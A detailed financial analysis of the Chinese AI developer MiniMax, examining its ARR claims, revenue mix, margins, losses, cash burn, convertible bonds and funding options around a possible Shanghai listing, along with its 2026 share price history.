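Jiemian gave no dollar amount for the new ARR. Other reports, including AllMind's *MiniMax Revenue More Than Doubles To At Least $300 Million*, put it at US$300 million or more. That number probably comes from doubling February's ARR, which Yan had put at more than US$150 million. This calculation is slightly imprecise because the two months before the announcement began in late March. If sales had grown between February and late March, the true figure for May would be higher.

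MiniMax has not published a formula for ARR. Yan gave the February figure on the results call without defining it, and the half-year accounts do not mention ARR. Companies often calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12, and MiniMax may do the same.

Much of MiniMax's revenue is recurring only in a loose sense. The company says in its pre-listing document that its Open Platform earns money mainly from API calls, which are requests that customers' software sends to a model, and that it charges for them by the token. Customers can stop sending requests if they find a cheaper model. MiniMax also sells subscriptions, including a Token Plan for developers, which are closer to what investors usually mean by recurring revenue.

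The accounts suggest that customers commit for only short periods. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company booked 71% of first-half revenue at a single point in time, up from 60% a year earlier. It booked the rest gradually, as it would for a subscription. At the end of June, customers had paid US$18.3 million for services they had not yet received, equal to about three weeks of sales at the second-quarter rate.

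### Checking ARR against revenue

MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 was US$116.6 million, or about US$233 million annualized, well below the US$300 million reported for May. Both figures can be right, because the half-year figure averages in the slower months at the start of the year.

Revenue by quarter allows a better check. MiniMax told analysts in August that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, according to Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). Since the two quarters add up to US$116.6 million:

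First quarter = 116.6 ÷ (1 + 1.818) = US$41.4 million

Second quarter = 116.6 − 41.4 = US$75.2 million

| Date of ARR | ARR | Revenue in the same quarter, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over US$150 million | US$165 million |
| Late May 2026 | Over US$300 million, by outside calculation | US$301 million |
| August 2026 | Over US$800 million | Not yet published |

The February and May figures are consistent with MiniMax's reported second-quarter revenue. If ARR was US$150 million at the end of March, doubled by the end of May and kept growing at that pace through June, second-quarter revenue would have been about US$66 million. MiniMax reported US$75 million, which fits an ARR of roughly US$340 million at the end of May. This is only a rough check because it assumes that all revenue counts towards ARR, but the May claim does not look inflated.

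The research firm Sacra's estimate that annualised revenue reached US$400 million by April looks too high. It implies sales of about US$33 million that month, which would leave only US$42 million for May and June together. Sales would then have had to fall while MiniMax was reporting rapid growth.

The August claim is more impressive but harder to check, because no accounts for the period have come out. Yan said ARR had passed US$800 million, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's revenue jumps 280% as business customers drive growth* (2026). That is about US$67 million a month, against a monthly average of US$25 million in the second quarter. It is plausible, because an ARR of US$340 million at the end of May would have reached about US$800 million by mid-August if it had kept doubling every two months.

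MiniMax's results for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, will be the first full test of the ARR figure. If ARR stayed at US$800 million from August to December, those five months would bring in US$333 million. July probably brought in about US$50 million, so full-year revenue should be close to US$500 million. A total below US$400 million would suggest that the August rate did not last, or that MiniMax's ARR includes sales that never became revenue. A Shanghai prospectus with accounts to September could allow an earlier check.

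### How much of the growth came from M2.7

The timing supports M2.7 as a cause of the doubling. The model went on sale about a week before the two months began, and MiniMax did not release its successor, M3, until 1 June. MiniMax withheld the weights for the first 24 days, then released them under a licence that restricted commercial use. Businesses that wanted M2.7 therefore had good reason to buy it from MiniMax, which would have increased the company's sales.

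Usage was already growing quickly before M2.7 came out. By February, customers were using more than six times as many tokens a day on the M2 models as in December. Use under the subscription for programmers had grown more than tenfold. M2.5 came out during that period, and developers were also adopting OpenClaw, a popular personal-agent program that uses a lot of tokens. MiniMax credited its first-half growth in business revenue to more paying customers, more API calls and the Token Plan, but did not break down revenue by model.

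M2.7 probably helped MiniMax keep and win customers in a market that was already expanding, but calling it the cause of the doubling would overstate its role. On the March call, a CICC analyst asked whether the jump in use was a one-off. Yan replied that it was the start of a long-term trend, but expected growth to come in steps. Annualizing one good month's revenue is a poor way to measure that kind of growth.

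Alibaba, a major shareholder, contributed little to the growth through its purchases. It spent US$501,704 on MiniMax's API services in the first half, less than 0.5% of MiniMax's revenue, according to MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Its purchases could increase, because the two companies raised the limit on these sales from US$0.65 million to US$7.5 million for 2026, and to US$22 million for 2027, but US$7.5 million is still less than 1% of an ARR of US$800 million.

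Higher prices are another possible explanation, but the evidence conflicts. A Caixin headline (2026) on 1 June described M3 as much more expensive, but MiniMax said in August that M3 cost the same as the M2 series. The company may have lowered the price in between, or the two statements may refer to different versions.

Over a longer period, the average price per token seems to have fallen a lot, unless much of the new use was free. Customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, while ARR grew only about fivefold between February and August.

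### From apps to business customers

MiniMax earned most of its money from consumer apps in the first half of 2025, but a year later most came from selling access to its models.

| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Platform and other business services | US$9.2 million (30.3%) | US$73.9 million (63.4%) |
| Apps | US$21.2 million (69.7%) | US$42.6 million (36.6%) |
| Mainland China | US$8.6 million (28.2%) | US$45.7 million (39.2%) |
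| Outside the mainland | US$21.9 million (71.8%) | US$70.8 million (60.8%) |

App revenue doubled over the year, but the apps' share of revenue fell because the other business grew eightfold. By August, business customers accounted for about 80% of ARR. The remaining 20% would be US$160 million a year from the apps, almost twice their first-half rate. MiniMax released a new video model, H3, at the end of July, which may have helped.

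MiniMax had 214,000 business customers and developers at the end of 2025, more than 1 million in late May and more than 2 million in August. Many of them must be very small, since first-half revenue from business services was about US$74 for each of the 1 million customers in May. That revenue also includes payments from individuals, such as hobbyists and freelance programmers.

The shift makes revenue less dependent on the popularity of a few apps, but it exposes MiniMax to customers who can compare prices and switch easily. Customers owed the company US$39.1 million at the end of June, up from US$10.7 million six months earlier. The June balance equals roughly 47 days of sales at the second-quarter rate, which is not alarming for a company selling to businesses.

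Sales outside the mainland more than tripled over the year, but mainland sales grew more than fivefold. A higher share of sales from the mainland may make MiniMax easier for Shanghai investors to understand. It also means more direct competition with other Chinese developers, several of which sell at very low prices.

### The fall in gross margin

MiniMax's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, fell from 25.4% in 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Those costs include the computing power that runs its models for customers.

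In its half-year results, MiniMax compared the 17.9% with 12.1% in the first half of 2025 and credited the improvement to more efficient infrastructure. Comparing the same half of each year is normal practice, but here it hides a sharp fall in between. MiniMax's gross profit was about US$20.1 million in the whole of 2025, of which only US$3.7 million came in the first half. The margin for the second half of 2025 was therefore:

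(20.1 − 3.7) ÷ (79.0 − 30.4) = about 34%

MiniMax's margin almost halved in six months, unless the company has since moved some costs from one category to another. In March it said the cost of running its M2 models had fallen by more than 50% per million tokens between December and February. A lower margin despite lower costs suggests lower prices, heavier use by customers on fixed-price plans, or a change in what MiniMax sells. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company's half-year results did not give separate margins for apps and business services.

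Gross margin is the weakest part of MiniMax's case for growth. At 17.9%, an extra US$100 million of sales would leave less than US$18 million to pay for research, staff and marketing, and the company's adjusted net loss for the half-year was already US$293 million. Reviewers in Shanghai have good reason to ask what margin each business earns and whether the newest customers are profitable.

### M3, M3.1 Flash and M4

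M3 continued the move towards coding, agents and professional work. In August, Yan described two planned successors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動*. M3.1 would be more stable, cheaper to run and better at unfamiliar agent tasks, so that more people could use it. M3 Pro would be far larger, with almost 3 trillion parameters.

Neither appeared quickly. M3.1 Flash came out in October, after more than four months without a new text model. During that gap, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, with an emphasis on programming and cybersecurity. On the March call, Yan had boasted of releasing M2, M2.1 and M2.5 within 108 days, calling it the fastest pace in the industry.

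MiniMax priced M3.1 Flash well below its earlier models, and Caixin described the release as an attempt to win customers looking for good value. The low price makes sense because MiniMax's customers can switch easily, but the company's first-half margin was thin. An 18% price cut across all its services would have wiped out its gross profit if costs had stayed the same. M3.1 Flash therefore has to be much cheaper to run than the models it replaces, or higher usage will add to the losses.

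M4 followed in December. It is close to the size Yan had given for M3 Pro and may be the same project under a new name.

MiniMax competes mainly on cost. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* grouped it with DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative to closed American systems. The growth in MiniMax's sales shows that the market for such alternatives is large, but DeepSeek and Zhipu compete for many of the same customers. MiniMax's strength in video and speech sets it apart somewhat. Developers downloaded H3 more than 24 million times in a little over three weeks.

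M4 gives MiniMax a chance to compete on quality as well as price. Its effect on sales will be hard to see for some time, because the 2026 accounts will include less than a month of M4 revenue.

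## Losses, computing costs and the money already raised

MiniMax does not need money from the Shanghai listing to get through 2026. At the end of June it held US$1.32 billion in cash, deposits and financial investments, and in July it raised about US$2.03 billion more. Its position in 2027 is less comfortable because it plans to spend most of the July money by the end of that year and may also have to repay about US$850 million of bonds.

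### Why the 2025 loss was so large

MiniMax lost US$1,872 million in 2025, almost 24 times its revenue. Most of that loss involved no spending at all.

The main cause was the preferred shares. Investors could, under some conditions, ask MiniMax to buy them back, so the company had to count them as debt until its Hong Kong listing. Whenever the company became more valuable, the debt grew, and the increase counted as a loss. If an investor's US$100 stake rose to US$230, MiniMax reported a US$130 loss, although nobody had paid anything. By the end of 2025, this debt stood at US$3.60 billion, more than twice what private investors had put into the company.

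MiniMax also publishes an adjusted net loss, which was US$251 million in 2025. This figure excludes a total of US$1,621 million for the revaluation of the preferred shares, the cost of paying staff in shares, and the expenses of the listing.

MiniMax's August circular to shareholders links the larger loss to a US$1,375.7 million revaluation figure. The wording is ambiguous, but the figure is almost certainly the increase in revaluation losses from 2024, not the total for 2025. If it were the total, share-based pay and listing expenses would have come to about US$245 million for the year, but they were less than US$10 million in the first half. The full revaluation loss for 2025 was probably close to US$1.6 billion.

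The adjusted loss is the better guide to how the business was doing. It rose by less than 3% in 2025, from US$244 million in 2024, while revenue more than doubled.

### Why the net loss shrank in 2026 while the adjusted loss doubled

In the first half of 2026 the two measures moved in opposite directions. The net loss fell 11% and the adjusted loss rose 111%.

| US$ million | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
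|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Less: revaluation losses | 253.9 | 31.0 |
| Less: share-based pay | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Less: listing expenses | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Adjusted net loss (rounded) | 138.7 | 293.0 |

The preferred shares converted into ordinary shares on 9 January, so MiniMax had only a few days of revaluation to report in 2026. This reduced the net loss by US$223 million, but the rest of its results worsened by US$179 million.

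Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026) reported that the shares rose by as much as 7.3% on the morning after the results. Investors had good reason to like the revenue growth, but the narrower loss was no reason to buy because it came from an accounting change publicly known since January.

MiniMax's adjusted loss grew to 2.6 times its previous size in six months, from about US$112 million in the second half of 2025. The comparison with the first half of 2025 also makes the increase in spending look more gradual than it was.

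Revaluation could distort MiniMax's net loss again. The company issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds in July, and if their estimated value falls along with the share price, it may book a gain in the second half of 2026. That gain would reduce the net loss without any improvement in operations. MiniMax's adjusted loss also excludes changes in the value of convertible bonds, so it is the better figure to check first in the annual results in March.

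The adjusted loss also has a weakness, as it excludes share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders because it reduces their stake in the company. Including it would raise the first-half loss only slightly, to US$321 million.

### Research and computing costs

Higher research and development spending accounts for the whole increase in the adjusted loss. MiniMax spent US$296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

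| Period | Research and development (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.6 |
| 2023 | 70.0 |
| 2024 | 189.0 |
| 2025 | 252.8 |
| First half of 2026 | 296.9 |

Most of the research spending goes to computing. MiniMax had 568 full-time employees at the end of June, and their pay, including shares, came to US$68.9 million for the half-year. Even if all of them had worked in research, their pay would make up less than a quarter of research spending. MiniMax attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training its models.

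MiniMax's research spending grew by 139% while its revenue grew by 283%, which the company calls a sign of better research efficiency. It spent about US$2.55 on research for each dollar of revenue, down from US$4.09 a year earlier. But research spending started from a much larger base, so it still rose by US$173 million, twice the US$86 million increase in revenue. MiniMax keeps only a small part of its revenue after direct costs, so the extra sales covered about a tenth of the extra research spending.

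Yan said in August that MiniMax devotes about four times as many resources to training text models as video models. He also aims to run M3.1 at about a third of what M3 cost to run at launch. This would improve MiniMax's margins, but most of its loss would remain. If the company had cut its entire first-half cost of sales by two thirds without changing its prices, it would have saved about US$64 million, or a fifth of its adjusted loss. Yan expects to pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices, so the benefit would be smaller unless usage grew a lot.

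### MiniMax used more cash than it lost

MiniMax's cash balance rose by US$272.5 million in the first half, but only because the company had raised new money. The January listing brought in about US$675 million after costs, at the HK$7.837 per US dollar that MiniMax uses in its August filings, and bank loans rose by US$98.1 million. A rough estimate of the cash that MiniMax used is therefore:

Opening balance + listing proceeds + new loans − closing balance

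1,050.3 + 675.4 + 98.1 − 1,322.8 = US$501 million

That is about US$84 million a month. Over the half-year, the total is around US$200 million more than the adjusted loss. The estimate ignores small items such as currency movements, but the balance sheet shows what accounts for most of the difference.

MiniMax's property and equipment rose from US$1.6 million to US$74.9 million, which suggests that it had begun buying hardware as well as renting it. Hardware purchases use cash immediately but are expensed over several years. Prepayments and similar items grew by US$249 million. MiniMax did not break this figure down in its half-year results, but the most likely explanation is advance payments for computing capacity.

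MiniMax owed its suppliers US$170.1 million at the end of June, up from US$57.7 million in December. It normally pays these bills within 30 to 90 days. If the amount owed had stayed at December's level, MiniMax would have used more than US$600 million in cash over the six months.

Some of the prepayments may have been one-off purchases that cover future needs, in which case US$84 million a month overstates the underlying rate of spending. But MiniMax was about to raise much more money so that it could spend faster.

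### What happened to the January money

By 21 August, a little over seven months after the Hong Kong listing, MiniMax had HK$1,363 million left of the HK$5,293 million it had received.

| Planned use | Amount (HK$ million) | Left on 21 August (HK$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure for model research | 2,646.7 | 0 |
| Model research staff | 1,058.7 | 843.4 |
| Product development resources | 794.0 | 0 |
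| Product development staff | 264.7 | 212.6 |
| Working capital and general purposes | 529.3 | 307.3 |
| Total | 5,293.4 | 1,363.3 |

MiniMax originally expected to finish spending the proceeds before the end of 2030. It now expects to spend the staff budgets by September 2028 and the working capital by June 2027. It has already spent the infrastructure budget, which was half of the total.

By contrast, about 80% of each staff budget remained, so MiniMax has not been short of money for hiring. It underestimated how quickly it would need the money budgeted for computing, which it had allowed itself up to five years to spend but needed within months.

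Gram Capital, which advised MiniMax's independent shareholders before the September vote, wrote that the company was consuming the January proceeds "at a relatively fast rate". This is true, but the table is a poor measure of how quickly MiniMax was running out of money, because the company also had about US$1 billion from before the listing and could choose which bills to charge to the proceeds. The cash estimate above is a better measure because it covers all of MiniMax's money.

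### The July placing

MiniMax announced its next fundraising on 10 July, as soon as it could. Hong Kong generally bars a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months, and MiniMax had listed there six months and a day earlier.

MiniMax sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each in a placing, a quick sale to selected investors, and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. After costs, the shares raised HK$9,444 million and the bonds HK$6,433 million, according to the company's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*. The total of HK$15,877 million was three times what the company had received in January.

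The placing came at a bad time for existing shareholders. Many early investors became free to sell on 9 July, and the shares fell 18% that day to HK$297.40. The placing price was 10% below that. *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026) reports that the shares closed at HK$268.60 after the announcement. At the 29 May closing price of HK$840, MiniMax could have raised the same amount by selling about 11.4 million shares, but the six-month restriction was still in force.

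MiniMax plans to spend 80% of the money it raised in July on AI infrastructure and model research. This includes new AI accelerators (specialised chips that train and run models) and high-bandwidth networks to connect them, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026). In its filings, MiniMax allocates another 10% to selling its agent products worldwide and developing them further, and 10% to working capital. Caixin's article assigns the whole remaining 20% to agent products.

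By 21 August MiniMax had spent HK$1,015 million of the July proceeds and had HK$14,862 million left. It expected to use the infrastructure money by the end of 2027, the product money by July 2028 and the working capital by June 2029.

MiniMax reported in its half-year results that on 30 June it had no detailed future plans for material investments or capital assets, and no significant capital commitments. Yet ten days later it announced a fundraising of HK$16 billion, mostly for infrastructure. The plan may have been at an early stage in June. The lack of commitments is good news for shareholders in one respect, because MiniMax could still slow its spending if it had to.

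### Why the bonds could cost cash in 2027

Bondholders can take repayment or exchange every HK$335 of bonds for one share, a price 25% above the HK$268 placing price. If they all chose shares, MiniMax would owe nothing on the bonds. A subsidiary issued the bonds, but the Cayman parent guarantees them and must pay if the subsidiary cannot.

The bonds fall due in 2027. MiniMax calls them "zero coupon", meaning they pay no regular interest. But The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds*, citing Bloomberg's account of the sales documents, instead gives a coupon of 2.75% a year and repayment at 102.75% of face value.

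The reported coupon is probably a misreading of the annual return that holders earn. A bond that pays no interest but repays 102.75% after about a year returns roughly 2.75%. If so, the bonds would fall due around mid-July 2027, about a year after MiniMax issued them on 16 July 2026. MiniMax's completion announcement gives only the year of maturity, and the 102.75% repayment price comes from press reports.

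At 102.75% of face value, MiniMax would have to repay HK$6,679 million, or about US$852 million. At face value, the repayment would be about US$829 million, so the uncertainty over the price makes little difference.

For each HK$335 of bonds, holders could take one share or about HK$344 in cash at maturity, and they will choose whichever is worth more. The shares traded at HK$185.10 on 16 October, according to Eastmoney. They would need to rise by about 86% from that level before a share was worth more than the cash.

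This is possible for such a volatile stock, which traded at HK$314 as recently as 27 August. But MiniMax cannot count on it, and a large repayment would come when the share price was low and raising new equity was expensive.

Repaying the bonds would also conflict with MiniMax's spending plan. About 40% of the July proceeds came from the bonds, and MiniMax intends to spend 80% of the total by the end of 2027, probably several months after the bonds fall due. It can carry out the plan only if the holders convert their bonds into shares, it repays them from its other cash, or it raises more money.

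### The company's figure of US$92.6 million a month

MiniMax's most useful guide to its future spending appears in the part of the August circular about cloud services. The company took the infrastructure and research share of the July proceeds and spread it over the time left until the end of 2027:

80% of HK$15,877 million = HK$12,701.6 million

HK$12,701.6 million ÷ 7.837 = US$1,620.7 million

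US$1,620.7 million ÷ 17.5 months = US$92.6 million a month

MiniMax describes this as additional research-related spending. Its research spending averaged US$49.5 million a month in the first half, so the new monthly total would be about US$142 million, almost three times as much.

The word "additional" may overstate the increase. The January infrastructure budget has run out, so some of the July money must pay for work that budget would otherwise have covered. MiniMax spent at least US$46 million a month from the January budget. If the July money first has to replace that spending, the real increase is closer to US$47 million. Chip purchases would also be recorded as equipment at first and added to research costs gradually.

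By 21 August MiniMax had used US$93 million of the infrastructure money, or about US$75 million a month, which is a little below the planned average. Five weeks is too short to tell whether it will meet the target.

### Higher limits at Alibaba Cloud

MiniMax made the calculation to justify a much higher limit on what it may buy from Alibaba Cloud. Because Alibaba is also a large shareholder, Hong Kong's rules require annual limits on these purchases.

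| Year | Old limit (US$ million) | New limit (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 115 | 300 |
| 2027 | 125 | 400 |
| 2028 | 135 | 500 |

MiniMax spent US$75.9 million with Alibaba Cloud in 2025. It spent US$75.6 million in the first six months of 2026 alone, two thirds of the old limit for that year. The companies had agreed the old limits only in December 2025, so this was another forecast of computing costs that lasted less than a year.

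Gram Capital showed how MiniMax could arrive at US$300 million for 2026. Alibaba Cloud's bills equalled 30% of MiniMax's research spending in 2025. Applying the same share to the extra US$92.6 million gives US$27.8 million a month. Doubling the first-half bill and adding five and a half months of extra purchases gives:

2 × 75.6 + 5.5 × 27.8 = US$304 million

MiniMax has not promised to spend up to the limits. To reach US$300 million this year, it would have to buy about three times as much from Alibaba Cloud in the second half as in the first. The limits are still good evidence of what management thought it might need, since it had to justify them to shareholders.

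The limits for later years may again prove too low. MiniMax based the 33% and 25% increases on the 34% growth in its research spending in 2025, but that spending grew four times as fast in the first half of 2026. More computing from other suppliers could ease some of the pressure on the limits. Yan said in August that a large domestic computing cluster would soon go online.

### How long the cash could last

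MiniMax's June balance and July proceeds total about US$3,349 million. How long that lasts depends mainly on whether spending rises as planned and whether the bondholders want cash.

The lower spending estimate assumes that MiniMax keeps using US$84 million a month, as it did in the first half. The higher one adds the company's full US$92.6 million, for a total of about US$176 million. Both estimates start from the end of June 2026 and assume that banks renew MiniMax's existing loans. The last column assumes that MiniMax repays US$852 million in July 2027.

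| Cash used each month | Cash runs out if holders take shares | Cash runs out if MiniMax repays the bonds |
|---|---|---|
| US$84 million | October 2029 | December 2028 |
| US$176 million | January 2028 | September 2027 |

The last column applies at the October share price. Its two dates are more than a year apart, which shows how much depends on MiniMax's own research decisions. If the July money partly replaces the January budget, as seems likely, MiniMax would use around US$130 million in cash a month. It could then repay the bonds and keep operating until about the start of February 2028.

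Faster sales growth would not change the estimate much unless MiniMax's margin also improved greatly. At the first-half margin, annual recurring revenue of US$800 million, the rate Yan gave in August, would produce about US$12 million a month after direct costs. That is about US$8 million more than the monthly average for the first half.

MiniMax would have to raise money or cut costs by these dates. They are not forecasts of failure, because a company would act before its cash ran out. In the most expensive case, it would need roughly US$670 million of new money to repay the bonds and maintain its spending until the end of 2027.

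### Shanghai or another source of money

In August MiniMax's directors said the company had no immediate need for more funding. The cash estimate supports this, since even in the most expensive case MiniMax would have enough to operate normally until the middle of 2027.

MiniMax therefore has some reason to wait. By the end of March, investors will have full-year results and a better idea of whether the August growth rate lasted. If the results are good, MiniMax might sell fewer shares to raise the same amount. But if it waits too long, it could have to negotiate when a bond repayment is only weeks away, and investors who know it needs the money could demand a lower price.

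Borrowing would let MiniMax avoid issuing shares at a low price. The company had only US$133.6 million in bank loans at the end of June and had not pledged any assets. The board objects that loans involve long negotiations and interest payments. The interest is a weak objection, because a loan big enough to repay the bonds would cost about US$34 million a year at an illustrative rate of 4%, which is small compared with MiniMax's research spending. Repaying the loan itself would be harder. MiniMax has no profits, so a bank would be relying on the company to raise money from someone else later. Borrowing could cover a delay of several months in the Shanghai listing, but it is a risky way to pay for years of research.

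Selling more shares in Hong Kong is the quickest option. MiniMax completed the July placing two trading days after announcing it and only had to file with the CSRC afterwards, whereas a Shanghai sale needs the regulator's registration first. Shareholders have already authorised the board to issue more shares. MiniMax could cover the US$670 million shortfall by selling about 32 million shares, or 9% of the company, at 10% below the 16 October price, though this would prove expensive if the share price recovered.

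A rights issue would be fairer because it would offer the new shares to all existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Those who took part would keep their percentage stake even if the price were low. The board rejected this route as slower and more expensive, and underwriters would indeed charge for guaranteeing the sale. But the objection is weaker for a company that has many months to prepare, and weaker still when the alternative is a Shanghai listing, which takes even longer.

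A Shanghai listing could bring in permanent capital from investors who cannot easily buy the Hong Kong shares, perhaps at a higher price. The money would be in yuan, which would suit MiniMax if it bought more computing from domestic suppliers. But HK$14.9 billion of the July proceeds was still unspent in August, so the company would have to explain what the extra money was for. More computing would be a believable answer, given how quickly MiniMax spent its January budget, but reviewers could ask for better forecasts than it has made so far.

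The timetable is the main reason not to rely on the Shanghai offering to repay the bonds. Trading may not begin until the summer of 2027, and the bonds probably fall due in mid-July, so a suspension of a few weeks could leave MiniMax without the proceeds when it has to pay. It would be safer to set aside cash for the bonds, or arrange a loan in advance, and use the offering to pay for research from 2028 onwards.

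## The share price and the size of a Shanghai offering

MiniMax's Hong Kong shares closed at about HK$155 on Friday 4 December 2026. That was below the HK$165 buyers paid in January and less than a fifth of the price on the day MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement. At a lower share price, MiniMax would have to issue more shares in Shanghai to raise the same sum.

| Date in 2026 | Price (HK$) | Company value (HK$ billion) | What happened |
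|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 345 | 107 | First day of trading |
| 18 March | 1,330 (day's high) | 417 | Record high |
| 29 May | 840 | 264 | Tutoring agreement |
| 22 June | 615.50 | 193 | One-day rise of 24% |
| 9 July | 297.40 | 93 | Early investors free to sell |
| 27 August | 314 (midday) | 110 | Half-year results |
| 20 October | 168.30 (day's low) | 59 | Day after the M3.1 Flash launch |
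| 22 October | 160.70 | 57 | Fall below the January offer price |
| 25 November | 87.40 | 31 | Record-low close |
| 4 December | About 155 | 55 | Day after the M4 launch |

The company values account for the increase in shares from about 313.5 million in May to 352.5 million at the end of October. The October total comes from MiniMax's monthly return. The last price in the table is an estimate. The shares reached HK$195.80 on the morning of 4 December, according to Now Finance's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026). That was a rise of almost 48%, but they closed up only about 17%, according to Yicai's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026).

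By 25 November the shares had fallen below their October low. They dropped 13.81% that day to HK$87.40, according to Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*. They had lost 93% since March. MiniMax was then worth about RMB 27 billion, much closer than in October to the RMB 20 billion minimum for red chips, though that test uses a 120-day average. Over the next seven sessions the price rose by about 77%.

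### Few shares to trade, then many

Nobody records why investors sell, so the best test of an explanation is usually whether its timing fits.

A shortage of tradable shares probably helped push the price up in the spring. MiniMax sold 33.6 million shares in January, about 11% of the company, and roughly half went to cornerstone investors, who normally have to hold their shares for six months. If the pre-listing investors also couldn't sell, only about 17 million shares, or 5% of the company, could be traded freely. At the March peak those shares were worth about HK$23 billion and the whole company was valued at HK$417 billion, so fairly small purchases could move the price a lot.

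The main lock-up, during which early holders could not sell, ended on 9 July. By late August public shareholders owned about 218 million shares, including those from the July placing. Some of these shares may still have been under longer restrictions, but the number of tradable shares had clearly grown many times over.

The best-documented causes of the drop in the share price over the summer are the end of the lock-up and the placing announced the next day, because both events were public and the price moved at once. But the shares lost only about HK$94 on those two days, out of a total drop of HK$571 between 29 May and 10 July.

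Much of the fall came before the lock-up ended, with the shares dropping from HK$615.50 on 22 June to about HK$363 on 8 July. Investors knew the date, so those who were free to sell had a reason to do so before the locked-up holders could. This would explain the timing, though it is hard to prove. CNFOL's *MiniMax单日大涨近24%，科创板扩围+开源M3双轮驱动* (2026) had listed the end of the lock-up among events that might push the shares higher.

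Other Hong Kong listings had the same problem. The lock-up on 92.64% of the shares in Manycore, a Hangzhou software company, ended on 19 October, and the share price more than halved that month. On 20 October, Manycore's managers promised not to sell for 12 months, but the shares kept falling, according to Securities Times' *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026).

### Index funds and mainland buyers

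On 6 August MiniMax joined Stock Connect, the trading link through which mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares. The price rose by as much as 22.77% that day, according to a Caixin headline. Over the three sessions to 18 November, the stock fell 20.54% even though mainland investors bought HK$596 million more of it than they sold.

Index inclusion has had similarly mixed results. On 20 November the Hang Seng index company decided to add MiniMax to its China Enterprises Index from 7 December (Yi Wan, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*). The shares reached their record low three sessions later.

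More than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares, about a quarter of the company's value, changed hands on 4 December. The more obvious reason is the launch of M4 the previous evening, but funds that track an index may also have added to demand, because they usually buy just before a change to the index takes effect.

The rally had begun on 3 December, when rumours of M4 helped lift the shares by more than 19%. An investment director at Blue Water Capital told Now Finance that traders who had bet against the stock were probably buying it back to take their profits. He saw no clear improvement in the business. His explanation fits a sharp rise from a very low price, but it is an opinion.

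### Rival models and doubts about strategy

MiniMax's shares fell heavily when it halved the price of M3 in June, according to ifeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026). The cut also helps explain the conflicting accounts of M3's price. By 18 June, the last session before the 24% jump, the shares had fallen 41% since the tutoring agreement, to about HK$497.

The reasons for that jump are less clear. CNFOL credited the release of M3's weights and the extension of the fifth listing standard to AI developers. The extension probably helped, but investors had known about it since 17 June, so it is a weak explanation for a 24% rise five days later.

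Ifeng blamed the October fall on cheap new Chinese models, price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a poor reception for M3.1 Flash. But Now Finance's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價* reported that large brokers liked M3.1 Flash and thought it could bring in revenue sooner. The article blamed bad news across the AI sector and a weak Hong Kong market. Caixin mentioned the global fall in technology shares and MiniMax's long wait for a more capable model.

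The market-wide explanation has good support. On 22 October, when MiniMax fell below its offer price, Zhipu dropped almost 10% during trading. On the morning of 16 November, MiniMax was down more than 13% and Zhipu more than 10%, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%* (2026). A fault in one MiniMax model would not explain why both companies fell so sharply.

Eastmoney raised a longer-running doubt about MiniMax's strategy, which seemed to waver. Competition had moved towards coding, while the company was also spending on video, speech and music. Eastmoney also wrote that investors were no longer paying as large a premium for listed Chinese model developers because of their rarity. These are a journalist's judgements, but the spring share prices give some support to the one about strategy. Between 18 March and 22 June, MiniMax lost more than half its value while Zhipu rose to a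 record high.

### Zhipu's higher peak

Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 in January. They reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, almost 26 times the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than HK$1.3 trillion. MiniMax's shares never traded at much more than eight times their offer price. On the day Zhipu peaked, it was worth almost seven times as much as MiniMax.

In the spring, investors had favoured MiniMax because it earned more abroad than Zhipu, according to Caixin. Their preference had clearly changed by June.

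By 16 October, Zhipu's shares had fallen 82% from their peak and MiniMax's had fallen 86%. Zhipu was still worth HK$255.7 billion, about four times as much as MiniMax. On the morning of 4 December, Zhipu's shares traded at about HK$400, more than three times their offer price.

The gap in the companies' market values is much larger than the gap in their sales. At mid-October prices, Zhipu was worth about 300 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax about 105 times. MiniMax was worth only about ten times the annual recurring revenue it reported in August. A supporter could argue that Shanghai investors would see a bargain, though a sceptic could reply that MiniMax keeps little of each sale after computing costs, so investors should pay less for its revenue.

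### Why Shanghai and Hong Kong prices can differ

Holders could not move MiniMax shares between the two markets, so each price would depend on local supply and demand. Mainland investors face limits on sending money abroad and have fewer technology companies to choose from at home, while Hong Kong investors can compare MiniMax with companies around the world. A small Shanghai offering could also leave many buyers competing for few shares, as happened in Hong Kong in the spring.

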